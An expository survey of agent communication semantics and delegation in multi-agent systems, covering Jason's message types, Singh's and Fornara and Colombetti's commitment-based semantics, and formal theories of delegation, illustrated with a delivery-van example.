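With achieve, A specifies a result and leaves the method to B. With tellHow, it supplies a method without asking B to use it. Suppose the main road is closed and A knows another route:

```
.send(b, tellHow, { +!delivered(Box, T) : road_closed
                      <- load(Box);
                         drive_over_bridge;
                         unload(Box) })
```

If B accepts this message, it adds the plan to its library but has no new goal and does not move. The plan applies whenever B later gets a delivery goal while it believes the road is closed, whether the goal comes from A or another customer. If B's own plan also applies, B's selection function chooses between them. So even if A sends the plan and then the goal, B may deliver the box by its usual route.

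Accepting a method can nevertheless be riskier than accepting a goal. An achieve produces one event, which B handles with its own plans. A plan received through tellHow stays until something removes it, and it can be triggered by something other than a goal. For example, A could send a plan that makes B start a delivery whenever B comes to believe a new box has arrived, which would work as a standing order. The acceptance test is the only check before such a plan enters B's library, and the only protection against an untellHow that deletes B's delivery plan.

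A 2004 proposal by Ancona, Mascardi, Hübner and Bordini lets an agent that has no plan for an event ask other agents for one. If A gives B the job of delivering a box, B could then ask A how to do it instead of dropping the goal.

When A sends B an askHow about deliveries, A learns which plans B has, but not which one B used for box 17. *AgentSpeaX* (2026) addresses this by adding message types for exchanging explanations based on the plans an agent has executed.

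### What has changed in Jason

Jason's current documentation still lists tell, untell, achieve, unachieve and the three "how" types. Some of the details differ from the 2007 rules:

- AskIf is now askOne. The answer is a matching belief or `false`, and the sender can choose whether to suspend its intention while it waits. It can also set a time limit, so a silent B need not block A's order plan for ever.
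- A delegated goal now has a source label, which the formal rule for achieve omitted. B can therefore have one plan for A's jobs and another for everyone else's.
- Unachieve drops the goal. The 2007 rule only added an event and relied on the receiver to have a plan for it. KQML's version would have asked B to reverse the delivery.
- An agent that sends an askHow gets the plans in a variable and decides whether to add them to its library. Under the 2007 rules, it added them automatically.

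In 2019 Jason added one new message type, signal, which gives the receiver an event but no belief. If B tells A twice that the van is at the gate, A has one belief, but if B signals it twice, A gets two events. Signal therefore suits occurrences that can repeat, such as a ring at the door, while tell suits facts that A may need to look up later.

There is still no advertise type. Since 2018, agents have been able to register services with a directory that others can search for providers. When A's job arrives, B still applies its acceptance test and plans, whether or not it has registered.

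The message types themselves are AgentSpeak plans in a file that comes with Jason. Jomifred (2009), one of its developers, revised the plan for askHow to read:

```
+!kqml_received(Sender, askHow, Content, MsgId)
   <- .relevant_plans(Content, ListOfPlans);
      .send(Sender, tellHow, ListOfPlans, MsgId).
```

The same revision added a general handler for communication errors, which prints a message on the receiver's side and sends nothing back. Since 2016 a setting has let developers replace the whole file. B's programmer could make achieve always send an acknowledgement, or make it do nothing, and A's message would still be labelled achieve.

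Jason agents can also exchange messages with agents written in other languages through JADE, a platform that uses FIPA's format. In translation, tell becomes inform, askOne becomes query-ref and achieve becomes request. But the 2007 rules let an agent send a tell without meeting either of FIPA's preconditions for an inform, so a tell translated into an inform may not fit FIPA's definition of one. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their semantics formally covers only AgentSpeak agents. Anyone who can read B's program and current data can work out exactly what an achieve will do, but A normally sees only the messages.

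## Defining message types by public commitments

Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, proposes defining a message by the commitments it creates between its sender and receiver. An outsider can work out these commitments from the messages alone.

### The case for public meaning

Singh shares Wooldridge's practical objection that nobody can reliably work out a program's beliefs, even from its code. He also objects on philosophical grounds, because communication is public and mental states are private. A person who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, even without meaning to, and a shopper who presses "submit" has authorised a credit card charge.

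Interaction protocols are public, but Singh thinks rules about the order of messages are not enough. If a protocol specifies only that "agree" may follow "request", a designer could replace both words with arbitrary symbols without losing anything. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (2013) gives the example of banks settling a trade. A conventional protocol lists the messages the banks exchange but omits the fact that settling the trade discharges the commitments arising from it.

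### Three commitments in one message

Singh's account still includes belief and intention. He takes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes three claims at once: that the content is true, that the speaker is sincere, and that the speaker is justified in saying it. Singh turns each claim into a commitment. The speaker makes the first two commitments to the hearer and the third to the context group, the organisation or society in which the agents interact.

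| Message | Truth | Sincerity | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| B informs A that box 17 is in stock | the box is in stock | B believes that it is | B has reason to know |
| B promises A to deliver it | the delivery will happen | B intends it to happen | B can make it happen |

B has committed to being sincere with A, so A may challenge B's sincerity. A might detect insincerity if B tells another customer at about the same time that the shelf is empty. Without such a contradiction, A usually has no evidence, and Singh concludes that the sincerity commitment is of no use in open systems. In practice, an outsider can check only the other two commitments.

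Requests fit the scheme less well. Singh's formulas commit B to A to make the delivery as soon as A requests it, but he writes that A only expects B to take on the commitment and that B normally has to accept first. A's own commitment is to the group and amounts to vouching that B will become committed. That would be rash if B is a stranger, but it makes more sense if B has already agreed to honour A's requests. Singh notes that an explicit acceptance is then unnecessary.

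### A commitment with a condition

Commitments in business usually depend on something, such as payment. The standard notation therefore has a place for a condition as well as a result:

```
C(B, A, paid(12), delivered(box17, noon))

  debtor:     B
  creditor:   A
  condition:  A has paid 12
  result:     box 17 has reached the customer by noon
```

Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, treat every commitment as conditional. An unconditional commitment is one whose condition is already true. The following operations change B's commitment:

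| Operation | Who performs it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| create | B | the commitment begins to hold |
| detach | whoever makes the condition true | B owes the delivery unconditionally |
| discharge | whoever makes the result true | the commitment ends, satisfied |
| cancel | B | the commitment ends because B withdraws |
| release | A | the commitment ends because A lets B off |
| assign | A | B comes to owe the delivery to a creditor that A names |
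| delegate | B | another agent comes to owe A the delivery |

If a neighbour carries the box over at eleven, B's commitment is discharged, whether or not A has paid and whatever B intended at the time. Singh's earlier test for directives in *Communications* was stricter, because B had to keep intending the delivery until it happened. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999), whether a debtor has done what it owed depends on the state of the world, not on anyone's opinion. If A wants the customer to confirm the delivery, it has to include that confirmation in the result B commits to.

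Singh allows a debtor to create a commitment without the creditor's consent. Cristiano Castelfranchi had required the creditor to want the result and to accept the commitment. Singh replies that if he posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship, he is committed at once, before the student has read it. A creditor who does not want a commitment can release the debtor from it.

Cancelling needs more control, since a commitment that B could drop at will would be worth little to A. Singh leaves this control to the policies of the context group, which are often metacommitments, or commitments about commitments. A group might let a van cancel only before the customer pays.

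Khan and Lespérance object that a debtor could also escape a conditional commitment by keeping its condition false. For example, B might promise to deliver if A pays by ten, then change its mind and avoid A's payment until five past. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, replies that an agent would agree to such a deal only if it wanted the payment. He adds that a debtor should sometimes try to keep the condition false, as when it has promised compensation if it fails to deliver. The compensation example is a good reason not to oblige every debtor to bring about the condition. But his first point relies on B's private wishes, which a public definition was supposed to leave out. To be safe, A could ask B for a separate commitment to accept the payment.

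### Passing on a debt

"Delegate" has a narrower meaning here than in the van example, because it means passing an existing debt to a new debtor. Suppose B has promised A the delivery and wants another van, D, to make it. D's commitment has the same creditor, condition and result as B's:

```
B's commitment:  C(B, A, paid(12), delivered(box17, noon))
D's commitment:  C(D, A, paid(12), delivered(box17, noon))
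```

In Singh's ontology, only the new debtor or the context group can perform this operation, so B cannot get rid of its debt just by naming D. Chopra and Singh let B start the process by sending D a delegate message. This message changes no commitments, and D comes to owe the delivery when it sends A a create message. The rules require D to send the create message. Chopra and Singh do not consider whether D may refuse, because they assume that every operation succeeds.

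B stays liable in their version. D's message adds a second debtor without removing the first, and B must also send A a cancel message if it wants to drop out. In the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) describes delegation as replacing the debtor but adds that the first one "remains ultimately responsible (in our work)". The words in brackets suggest that other designers could choose differently. (Norman and Reed's logic of delegation also uses a social commitment.) Keeping B liable protects A, which did not choose D and need not hear from B about the change. If D delivers the box, both commitments are discharged. If nobody does, A can hold both vans to account.

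Delegation also leaves the creditor unchanged, which matters when the delegator is the debtor. Suppose A has promised to deliver the box to the customer and delegates that commitment to B. B then owes the delivery to the customer. A is still liable to the customer too, but has gained no claim against B. To gain one, A needs B to make it a promise, which A can obtain with an ordinary request.

### Why a request has to wait for an answer

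Fornara and Colombetti (2002), in *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, define message types as operations on commitment records. Each record has a state as well as a debtor, a creditor, a content and a condition. With S as the sender of the original message and R as its receiver, the main definitions are:

```
inform(S, R, p)     creates an active commitment:     S owes R that p
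promise(S, R, p)    creates an active commitment:     S owes R that p
request(S, R, p)    creates a proposed commitment:    R would owe S that p

accept, by R        turns the proposed commitment into an active one,
                    or a conditional one if it has an open condition
reject, by R        cancels the proposed commitment
```

Fornara and Colombetti call a proposed commitment a "precommitment". They need this concept because an agent cannot make another agent a debtor without having authority over it. Without that authority, a request only lets the receiver become a debtor by accepting. This agrees with Searle, who held that a request does not by itself oblige the hearer, and it fills the gap between Singh's formulas and his prose.

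B can respond to a request by accepting it, rejecting it or doing the job, which fulfils the commitment without an acceptance. If B does none of these, the proposed commitment lapses after a set time, so A knows when it can stop waiting. Under Smith and Cohen's definitions, a silent B could leave A committed to a team that never forms. Fornara and Colombetti don't treat B's silence as a breach, but they suggest that agents might commit themselves to answering one another when they join a conversation, an idea they leave for later work.

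As in FIPA's standard, a question is a kind of request, so B owes A an answer only if it accepts the question. A proposal combines a conditional request with a conditional promise. For example, A asks B to deliver if A pays, and promises to pay if B agrees.

Only the creditor can cancel an accepted commitment in this system, so "cancel" here corresponds to Singh's "release". Once B has accepted the job, it cannot end the commitment by announcing that it has changed its mind.

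Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti apply the approach to FIPA's message names in *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions*. An agree message activates a proposed commitment, and a refuse message cancels it. B may therefore refuse a job even when its van is empty, which FIPA's own definition does not allow. The paper leaves out confirm and disconfirm, which depend on what the sender thinks the receiver believes.

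### Box 17 misses its deadline

Suppose A asks about the box and then proposes to pay 12 by ten o'clock for delivery by noon. Under Fornara and Colombetti's definitions, the records change as follows:

| Time | Event | B owes A an answer | B vouches for the stock | B owes A the delivery | A owes B the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A asks whether box 17 is in stock | proposed | | | |
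| 9:01 | B informs A that it is | fulfilled | active | | |
| 9:10 | A scanner finds the box on the shelf | fulfilled | fulfilled | | |
| 9:30 | A makes its proposal | fulfilled | fulfilled | proposed | conditional |
| 9:32 | B accepts | fulfilled | fulfilled | conditional | active |
| 9:50 | A pays | fulfilled | fulfilled | active | fulfilled |
| 11:15 | B reports that the van has broken down | fulfilled | fulfilled | active | fulfilled |
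| 12:00 | The box has not arrived | fulfilled | fulfilled | violated | fulfilled |

If B had rejected the proposal at 9:32, neither side would have owed anything. If B had accepted and A had not paid by ten, A would have violated its commitment and B's would have been cancelled.

B's report at 11:15 does not change its commitment to deliver the box. In the joint-intention account, B is free once A acknowledges that the delivery has become impossible. In the public-commitment account, the report is an inform, which commits B to the truth of what it says about the van, but only A can cancel the commitment to deliver. If A does nothing, B is in breach at noon, even if the report was honest and the breakdown unavoidable. Delivering the box at 1:00 would not undo the violation.

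Fornara and Colombetti also use the records to check a protocol before anyone runs it. A protocol is sound only if it has at least one final state, every state is reachable, and no final state contains an open commitment. The exchange about box 17 ends with a violated commitment but still meets these conditions, because violated commitments count as closed.

### Keeping the record when messages cross

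In Fornara and Colombetti's design, a shared system holds all the records, and a component called a notifier reports when a commitment's content becomes true or false. This suits a marketplace with a single operator. Singh's design needs fewer components, since anyone who observes the messages, including one of the agents, can keep a record. In both designs someone has to check whether the box arrived, because the messages prove only that B owed the delivery. Singh refers disputes to the context group, which in a computer system would usually mean some kind of leader.

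If A and B each keep their own record, they can disagree even when both are honest. Suppose B offers to deliver for 12, hears nothing and repeats the offer while A's rejection is already on its way. B sees the rejection last and concludes that the offer is no longer open, while A sees the repeated offer last and concludes that it is. They can also disagree if A's payment and B's cancellation cross in transit.

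Chopra and Singh reject the obvious remedy of acknowledgements, because B would then need A's approval to cancel or even to discharge its own commitment. They propose these rules instead:

- Repeating an offer has no effect if the same offer, or a better one, has already been made.
- A rejection removes the offer and any weaker version of it, and also counts if it arrives before the offer does. It has no effect while a better offer stands.
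- A creditor that learns that the condition has come true tells the debtor, and a debtor that learns that the result has come true tells the creditor.
- The parties settle in advance whether a payment overrides a cancellation that crosses with it, or the other way round.

Under these rules, B's repeated offer has no effect, so both agents agree that A has rejected it. To make the same offer again, B must put a new reference number in the terms. If a payment crosses with a cancellation and payment takes priority, B must renew its commitment when the money arrives. If cancellation takes priority, A must release B, and has then paid for nothing unless another commitment covers refunds.

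Chopra and Singh prove that agents that follow the rules stay aligned. Once every message has arrived and the agents have sent all the notices they owe, a debtor recognises every commitment that its creditor does. This is much weaker than the mutual belief that joint intentions require, and agents can reach it with finitely many messages. The proof assumes that messages are never lost and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. The proof does not cover cheating. If payment takes priority, A could read B's cancellation, pay anyway and pretend that the two messages crossed.

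### What B vouches for

Fornara and Colombetti define inform and promise with the same formula. If B informs A that it will deliver the box by noon, B takes on the same commitment to A as if it had promised to do so. They acknowledge that this leaves out Searle's direction of fit, which they expect to matter most when an agent violates a commitment.

Singh separates the two cases into *dialectical* commitments, which are positions an agent takes on what is true, and *practical* commitments, which are obligations to bring something about. A stock quote could be either, since it may report the current price or offer to sell at that price. B's statement about box 17 would normally be dialectical. If the shelf turns out to be empty, A can hold B responsible for a false statement, but B does not have to find another box and put it there, as it would if the commitment were practical.

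In Singh's logic, every commitment ends when its content is true, so B could not be committed to its statement that the box is in stock if the box was there all along. Singh avoids this problem by evaluating commitments that arise in a dialogue within that dialogue. B then has to stand by its statement until the two agents have established that the box is there. This gives inform a sensible meaning, but the designer must also specify what counts as establishing a fact, such as a scan or A's failure to object.

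### After a breach

At noon the record shows that B has violated its commitment, but nothing in Fornara and Colombetti's 2002 definitions makes B return the 12 or pay a penalty. Singh expects a metacommitment to prescribe what a defaulting debtor owes instead. For the van, this could be a second conditional commitment:

```
C(B, A, paid(12) and not delivered(box17, noon), refunded(12))
```

B could break this one too, so at some point the context group has to do something that B cares about, such as excluding B from the market. Singh mentions exclusion as a possible consequence of breaking a group's taboos but does not specify a general system of penalties.

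Fornara and colleagues add norms, which are rules that create, change or cancel commitments when certain events occur. In their example, a norm obliges an auctioneer to open an auction at the start time if at least two participants have joined. A marketplace could use a similar norm to make vans owe refunds after missed deadlines. Fornara and colleagues also distinguish authorisation from permission. Only the auctioneer is authorised to open the auction, so a declaration by anyone else has no effect. If the auctioneer opens it when a norm forbids this, the auction is still open, but the auctioneer has violated the norm and may face a sanction, though the paper does not define the sanctions.

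### The 2025 tools

*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) presents the current software for this approach. The software is based on information protocols, which specify what an agent must know before it can send each message instead of fixing the order of messages. In the paper's example, a buyer sends a request containing an order number and an item. The buyer may then pay and the seller may ship, in either order or at the same time. The agents can tolerate messages that arrive late, twice or out of order, so they do not need the orderly delivery that the 2009 proof assumed.

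| Tool | What it does | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tango | checks protocols for errors | stable |
| Kiko | shows an agent which messages it can send next | stable |
| Mandrake | handles late or missing messages | stable |
| Orpheus | supports protocols in Jason agents | beta |
| Cupid | turns definitions of commitments into database queries | beta |
| Azorus | lets Jason agents reason about commitments | alpha |

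Tango checks that every exchange can be completed and that no two messages can set the same piece of information independently. Chopra and colleagues ran it on two small purchase protocols. The first has 12 possible complete runs, which Tango reduced to one for checking, and it passed each test in about a thousandth of a second. The second contained deliberate errors, with both the payment and the shipment setting the field "paid" and no message setting the field "status". Tango found both faults and gave an example of each.

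Tango checks only that an exchange could be completed, so a seller may still never ship under a protocol that passes. Mandrake helps with some of these cases. For example, a seller that has shipped but received no money cannot tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it, so the seller's programmer can use Mandrake to write a rule that sends a daily reminder, up to five times.

Cupid and Azorus are the tools that deal with commitments between agents. Cupid translates a commitment's definition into queries over a message database. Azorus builds a version of Cupid into Jason so that an agent can look up a commitment's state and act on it. Chopra and colleagues describe both tools but report no tests of them, and they acknowledge that researchers only recently worked out how to combine commitments with information protocols in agent programs.

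## Delegation as a message type of its own

KQML, FIPA's library and Jason have no message type called "delegate", so A has to send an achieve or a request to hand over the delivery of box 17. Chopra and Singh have a "delegate" type, but it transfers an existing commitment to a new debtor. A separate type is worth having only if delegating does something that requesting does not.

Much of the later work on this question starts from the theory in Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone's *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They wrote it partly because people often define a software agent as a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, which already presupposes an idea of delegation.

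### Delegating without a message

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that agent A delegates to agent B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes that action in its plan. B adopts a goal of A's when B has that goal because A has it, and only for as long as A has it. Delegation and adoption are each a fact about one agent's mind, so A can delegate to an agent that has adopted nothing, or even to something that has no beliefs or goals.

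The object of delegation is a task, defined as a pair of an action and its result. For box 17, the action might be driving the box across town, and the result is that the customer has it. If A delegates an action, it also delegates some result of that action. If A delegates a result, it also delegates at least one action that produces it, though A may not know which.

The theory has three strengths of delegation:

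- **Weak.** Every morning B delivers whatever is on the outbound shelf. A sees that box 17 is already there and leaves the delivery to B, which does not know that A is counting on it.
- **Mild.** Box 17 is in the wrong aisle, so A moves it to the outbound shelf. A has now induced B to deliver the box, but has not asked it to.
- **Strict, or strong.** A asks B to deliver the box, and B agrees.

In weak delegation, A wants the task done and believes that B can do it and will do it in time. A also prefers that B do it, makes that its goal, and intends not to do the task itself while it has this goal. If B doesn't do the task, A has no grounds for complaint against B.

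Strict delegation adds an agreement, after which A and B mutually believe all of this and also that B is socially committed to A, that B knows what A wants and that B intends to do the task. The definition is demanding because it requires both the private intention and the social commitment, which the two main approaches to message semantics treat as alternatives. If B says yes without meaning it, B does not believe that it intends to do the task, so there is no mutual belief and no strict delegation. Under commitment semantics, B would still be committed to A to do the task.

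Lorini, Troquard and colleagues (2007), in *Delegation and mental states*, turned part of the theory into logic. Their slides, also called *Delegation and mental states*, list the weak, mild and strict kinds but concentrate on a simpler division between passive and active delegation. Gabriela delegates passively if she just expects her flatmate to clean the bathroom. With p as the result, the definitions come to this:

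```
PassiveDel(A, B, p)
  A wants B to see to it that p
  A does not believe that p is already true
  A thinks B may see to it that p whatever A does now

ActiveDel(A, B, p)
  A wants B to see to it that p
  A does not believe that p is already true
  A believes B will not see to it that p unless A intervenes
  A does not believe that p will come about whatever B does
```

In their logic, an agent intends something only if it believes that its own intervention is needed, so nobody can intend the sun to rise. Two theorems follow. In active delegation, A intends B to see to it that the box arrives. In passive delegation, A cannot intend this, because A thinks B may deliver the box anyway. FIPA's request has a similar condition, since A must not send one if it believes that B already intends to deliver the box.

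Sending a message is therefore one way to delegate actively, and moving the box to the right shelf is another. Neither definition requires B's agreement, so active delegation can also leave B uncommitted.

### How much A leaves open

A can delegate the same delivery in more or less detail. It could tell B to take box 17 from shelf 4, drive down Mill Road and hand the box over at number 9. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this closed delegation, because B only has to carry out the steps. In open delegation, A might tell B to get the box to the customer by noon, and B would have to find a route and fit the delivery among its other stops.

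A can also leave open when or under what conditions B should act. "Deliver the box once the customer has paid" gives B a definite condition to check, while "Deliver it if that seems necessary" lets B decide what the condition is.

A may choose open delegation to save effort, but often it has no alternative because it lacks local knowledge. For example, A does not know that Mill Road flooded ten minutes ago. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that delegation to an autonomous agent is always somewhat open, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. If B also knows only its own part of A's plan, A and B can end up cooperating on a plan that neither fully knows.

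Who checks that the box has arrived is a separate decision. A can check, leave the check to B, give it to a third agent or do without one. The choice may be implicit in the agents' roles or earlier dealings. In the Jason exchange about box 17, A's order plan ended as soon as A sent the achieve message, so A implicitly gave up checking.

As A hands over more of the planning, deciding and checking, B becomes more autonomous in the task and A needs more kinds of trust. A has to trust B's driving in closed delegation, and in open delegation it also has to trust B to choose a sensible plan and stick to it.

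### Less, more or something else

Recipients do not always do exactly what the delegator specified, and sometimes they have good reasons. Suppose A tells B to take box 17 down Mill Road to the customer by noon, and plans to collect the customer's signature itself in the afternoon. B's help can then take several forms:

| Level of help | What B does with the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | achieves only part of it | B takes the box to a depot near the customer |
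| Literal help | does exactly what A delegated | B delivers the box by Mill Road before noon |
| Overhelp | does more, without changing A's plan | B also gets the signature |
| Critical help | achieves the result in a different way | B drives over the bridge because Mill Road has flooded |
| Critical overhelp | does more, in a different way | B drives over the bridge and gets the signature |
| Hyper-critical help | sets the task aside for an interest that A overlooked | B sees that the box is leaking and keeps it in the warehouse |

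B has to understand A's wider plan to give any of the last four kinds of help, and it can get that plan wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that a more intelligent recipient is also less predictable, so A is more likely to get something other than what it asked for.

Even when B correctly understands the plan and means well, A may object. If A has already sent C for the signature, B's extra effort is wasted and the customer has to sign twice. A may know that the bridge is too weak for a loaded van, or may think that changing the route is not B's job. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that B is "entitled" to act when both agents know that A is committed not to oppose B's action or be astonished by it. They think most of these conflicts are easy to settle because A normally expects such initiative, but they see more trouble in organisations, where roles and rank matter.

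In these cases, B's "I will" does not settle whether B is bound to A's instructions or to A's purpose. In commitment semantics, that depends on what the agents recorded as the result. If they recorded only that the customer must have the box by noon, the trip over the bridge discharges B's commitment. If they also specified Mill Road, the same trip violates it. Keeping back a leaking box violates the commitment in both cases unless A releases B, even though B has done A a favour.

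A message that named both the action and the result could specify which of the two B may change. This would be a modest reason for having a delegate type, since KQML's achieve carries only a result and FIPA's request only an action. But a designer could also put the missing part in the content of either message, as long as both agents knew how to read it.

### Delegation as a directive

In *Delegation as a communicative act*, Longin and Nguyen criticize Falcone and Castelfranchi for leaving the communication implicit. They argue that delegating always involves communicating, and that delegation is a directive in Searle's sense because its point is to get the hearer to act. They define it by the mental states that a speaker necessarily expresses in delegating. They acknowledge the argument for public semantics, but reply that social concepts such as commitments are only public expressions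 of what goes on inside agents, so an account of delegation should begin with agents' mental states.

They distinguish a form that the recipient can refuse, which is close to a request, from one that it cannot, which is close to an order. Each form has six conditions. (The letters in the first column label conditions, not agents.)

| Condition | If the recipient can refuse | If the recipient cannot refuse |
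|---|---|---|
| A | The delegator intends the recipient to do the action so as to achieve a goal | the same |
| B | The delegator thinks it possible that the recipient will do the action | the same |
| C | The delegator intends to communicate that it is relying on the recipient to do the action | the same |
| D, D′ | The delegator intends to communicate that the recipient has permission to do the action | The delegator intends to communicate that the recipient now has an obligation to do the action |
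| E, E′ | The delegator has the power and authority to give this permission | The delegator has the power and authority to impose this obligation |
| F, F′ | Beforehand, the action is forbidden to the recipient | Beforehand, the recipient has no obligation to do the action, but it will have one afterwards |

Their example of the refusable form is a car owner who asks a mechanic to repair the car. A mechanic may not take a stranger's car apart without permission, and the owner gives that permission by asking. In their example of the form that cannot be refused, the president of a company sends an employee to represent the company at a meeting with journalists.

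Longin and Nguyen distinguish delegating from requesting because delegating creates a norm, meaning a permission or an obligation, and a request need not. Permitting differs from both, since an agent can permit an action without wanting anyone to do it. The refusable form of delegation therefore combines a request with a permission.

### The formal definition

Longin and Nguyen state all this in a logic of belief, choice, action and obligation. In notation adapted to the van example, with a as the delivery and m as A's message, the parts are:

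```
Choice(A, p)      A has chosen p as a goal
Does(B, a)        B is going to do a
Does(A, m, p)     A is going to do m, and p will then be true
Next(p)           p will be true at the next moment
Oblig(p)          p is obligatory

Must(B, a)      =  Oblig(Does(B, a))
Forbid(B, a)    =  Oblig(not Does(B, a))
May(B, a)       =  not Forbid(B, a)

Rely(A, B, a)   =  Choice(A, Next(Does(B, a)))
Power(A, p, m)  =  A can do m, and p is true
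                   whenever A has just done m
CommInt(A, B, p, m)
                =  Choice(A, Does(A, m,
                     Bel(B, Choice(A, Bel(B, p)))))
```

The last definition, of a communicative intention, follows the philosopher Paul Grice. By sending m, A intends to make B believe that A wants B to believe p. As with Cohen and Perrault's INFORM, B may still decide not to believe p.

The refusable form of delegation is then:

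```
ReqDel(A, B, a, m)  =
      Does(A, m)                        A sends the message
  and Rely(A, B, a)                     condition A
  and CommInt(A, B,
        Rely(A, B, a) and May(B, a), m) conditions C and D
  and Power(A, May(B, a), m)            condition E
  and Forbid(B, a)                      condition F
```

Condition B does not need to be stated separately. In this logic, an agent cannot choose a goal that it believes to be impossible, so if agent A relies on agent B to do something, A must believe that B might do it.

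The form that B cannot refuse has the same structure:

```
OrdDel(A, B, a, m)  =
      Does(A, m)
  and Rely(A, B, a)
  and CommInt(A, B,
        Rely(A, B, a) and Must(B, a), m)
  and Power(A, Must(B, a), m)
  and not Must(B, a)
```

The change in B's position follows in a few steps. Take the refusable form first:

1. Before the message, Forbid(B, a) is true, so May(B, a) is false.
2. A sends the message.
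3. Power(A, May(B, a), m) means that May(B, a) is true whenever A has just sent it.
4. So B had no permission to deliver the box before the message, and has it afterwards.

With OrdDel, the same reasoning shows that B goes from having no obligation to having one. But the definitions build in both results through Power. Longin and Nguyen leave explaining how an order produces an obligation to future work. They suggest that the power comes from shared rules under which a certain act by A counts as giving B a permission or an obligation.

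If A uses the refusable form, B may take box 17 off the shelf, but it can also ignore the message without breaking any norm, just as it could ignore a FIPA request. The definition does not include an acceptance, so it does not show how B would become bound by accepting. If A uses the other form, B has to deliver because A has authority over B, whether or not B has agreed or intends to.

The formulas also omit parts of the informal conditions. Condition A includes a goal that A wants the delivery for, but Rely covers only B's action, so the formulas don't capture Falcone and Castelfranchi's distinction between literal and critical help. Rely also requires B to act at the next moment, which suits "shut the door" better than a delivery that B can make at any time before noon.

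Another difficulty is that a single message can satisfy both definitions. Longin and Nguyen say that the employee had neither an obligation nor a permission to go to the meeting. In their logic, lacking permission to do something is the same as being forbidden to do it, so condition F holds. The president's order creates an obligation. Since this logic rules out conflicting obligations, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so the order creates a permission too. The president communicates both, so the order meets every condition of ReqDel, the form with an option of refusal. Longin and Nguyen are right that neither form implies the other in general, but to prevent one message from satisfying both, they would have to add to ReqDel that B has no obligation after the message.

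### Was it forbidden before?

Condition F does most of the work of separating the refusable form from an ordinary request, and it fits the car well. It would also fit box 17 if the box were in a locked cage that B may not open without A's consent. Other cases fit less well:

- The depot lets any van on duty take any box from the outbound shelf. When A asks B to deliver box 17 from that shelf, B already has permission, so A has not delegated the delivery in this sense.
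- The box is in the cage. At 9:30 A asks B to deliver it, and B declines because the van is full. At ten another customer cancels, and A asks again in the same words. If nobody has withdrawn the permission that A gave at 9:30, the first message was a delegation and the second is not, although the second is the one that gets the box delivered.
- A asks B to look up the traffic on Mill Road. No rule mentions traffic reports. Because "permitted" in this logic means simply "not forbidden", B already has permission, and A cannot delegate the task.

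Most people would probably say that A delegates in all three cases. Condition F′ does better. If A repeats an order that B already has a duty to carry out, the second message seems to be a reminder, and the definition correctly does not count it as delegation.

Longin and Nguyen could drop condition F and keep D and E, so that a delegator would only have to make sure that the recipient has permission once the message arrives. That would cover the outbound shelf and the second request. But it would also turn many everyday requests into delegations whenever the sender has authority over the matter, making the distinction they wanted to draw much less clear. Condition F is better understood as describing one important kind of delegation, in which A hands over access or authority along with the work. A separate message type would be useful for that kind, because a program guarding the cage could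 infer from the type that B may now open it. Timothy Norman and Chris Reed, by contrast, argue that no separate act of delegating is needed.

### The Delegate protocol

A delegator usually remains responsible for the job, and a permission doesn't help it meet that responsibility. If A has promised the customer box 17 by noon, it needs to hear about a breakdown at 11:15, no matter who is driving. Eva Cogan, Simon Parsons and Peter McBurney addressed this in 2005 with a dialogue protocol called Delegate, which adds two moves, declare and subscribe.

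FIPA's library also has a subscribe type, which an agent uses to ask for a report whenever some value changes. A could attach such a subscription to an ordinary request, and FIPA's request protocol already requires B to report the outcome once B has agreed to the request. The need for reports is therefore a good argument for a protocol around the handover, but a weaker argument for a new message type.

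In a companion paper, *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?*, Cogan, Parsons and McBurney (2005) describe a system of dialogues in which agents give reasons for what they say. Its basic moves are assert, accept, question and challenge. Each agent has private beliefs, desires, intentions and obligations, and a "commitment store" that both agents can read. A commitment here is a proposition the agent is prepared to argue for, which is close to Singh's dialectical commitment.

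One rule connects this kind of commitment with duties. If B accepts the proposition that it has an obligation to deliver box 17, the delivery joins B's list of obligations. The agents in the paper may accept only what they have an acceptable argument for, meaning one that survives the known counter-arguments. An exchange under the paper's persuasion protocol could go like this:

1. A asserts that B has an obligation to deliver box 17.
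2. B has no argument for or against this, so it challenges the assertion.
3. A gives its reasons: a van with free space must take the boxes that A hands out, and B's van has free space.
4. B accepts each reason if it can, and then accepts the obligation. If B knows that the van is full, it can challenge the second reason instead.

For Longin and Nguyen, A's authority is enough to impose the obligation. In the persuasion protocol, that authority is a premise B can dispute, and the obligation is added to B's list only when B accepts it. But B must accept whatever it has an acceptable argument for, so if it has no good objection, it takes on the obligation even if it would rather not.

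### What A has to find out first

Cogan and colleagues mainly ask when it makes sense to begin a dialogue. They start from Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's well-known classification, which includes dialogues for seeking information, joint inquiry and persuasion. Descriptions of these types usually refer to what each party actually knows. Cogan and colleagues point out that an agent deciding what to say cannot use such descriptions, because it cannot look up what the other agent believes. They therefore rewrite the conditions in terms of the initiator's own beliefs and intentions.

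They also remove conditions that their protocols do not need. A can try to persuade B even if B does not want to settle the matter, as a door-to-door evangelist may do. A can also ask B for information without knowing whether B has it, as a lost person does when asking passers-by for directions.

Their work on delegation showed them that the classification had no place for a simple kind of question. Suppose A already believes that B's van is free and wants to check before handing over box 17. This is not information seeking, which requires A to have no view on the matter. FIPA's query-if has the same restriction. Nor is it persuasion, because A does not want to change B's mind. Cogan and colleagues add a type called Verify:

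```
Verify(A, B, p)
  precondition:  A intends to come to believe that B believes p
  1. A questions p
  2. B asserts p if it is allowed to;
     otherwise the dialogue ends unsuccessfully
```

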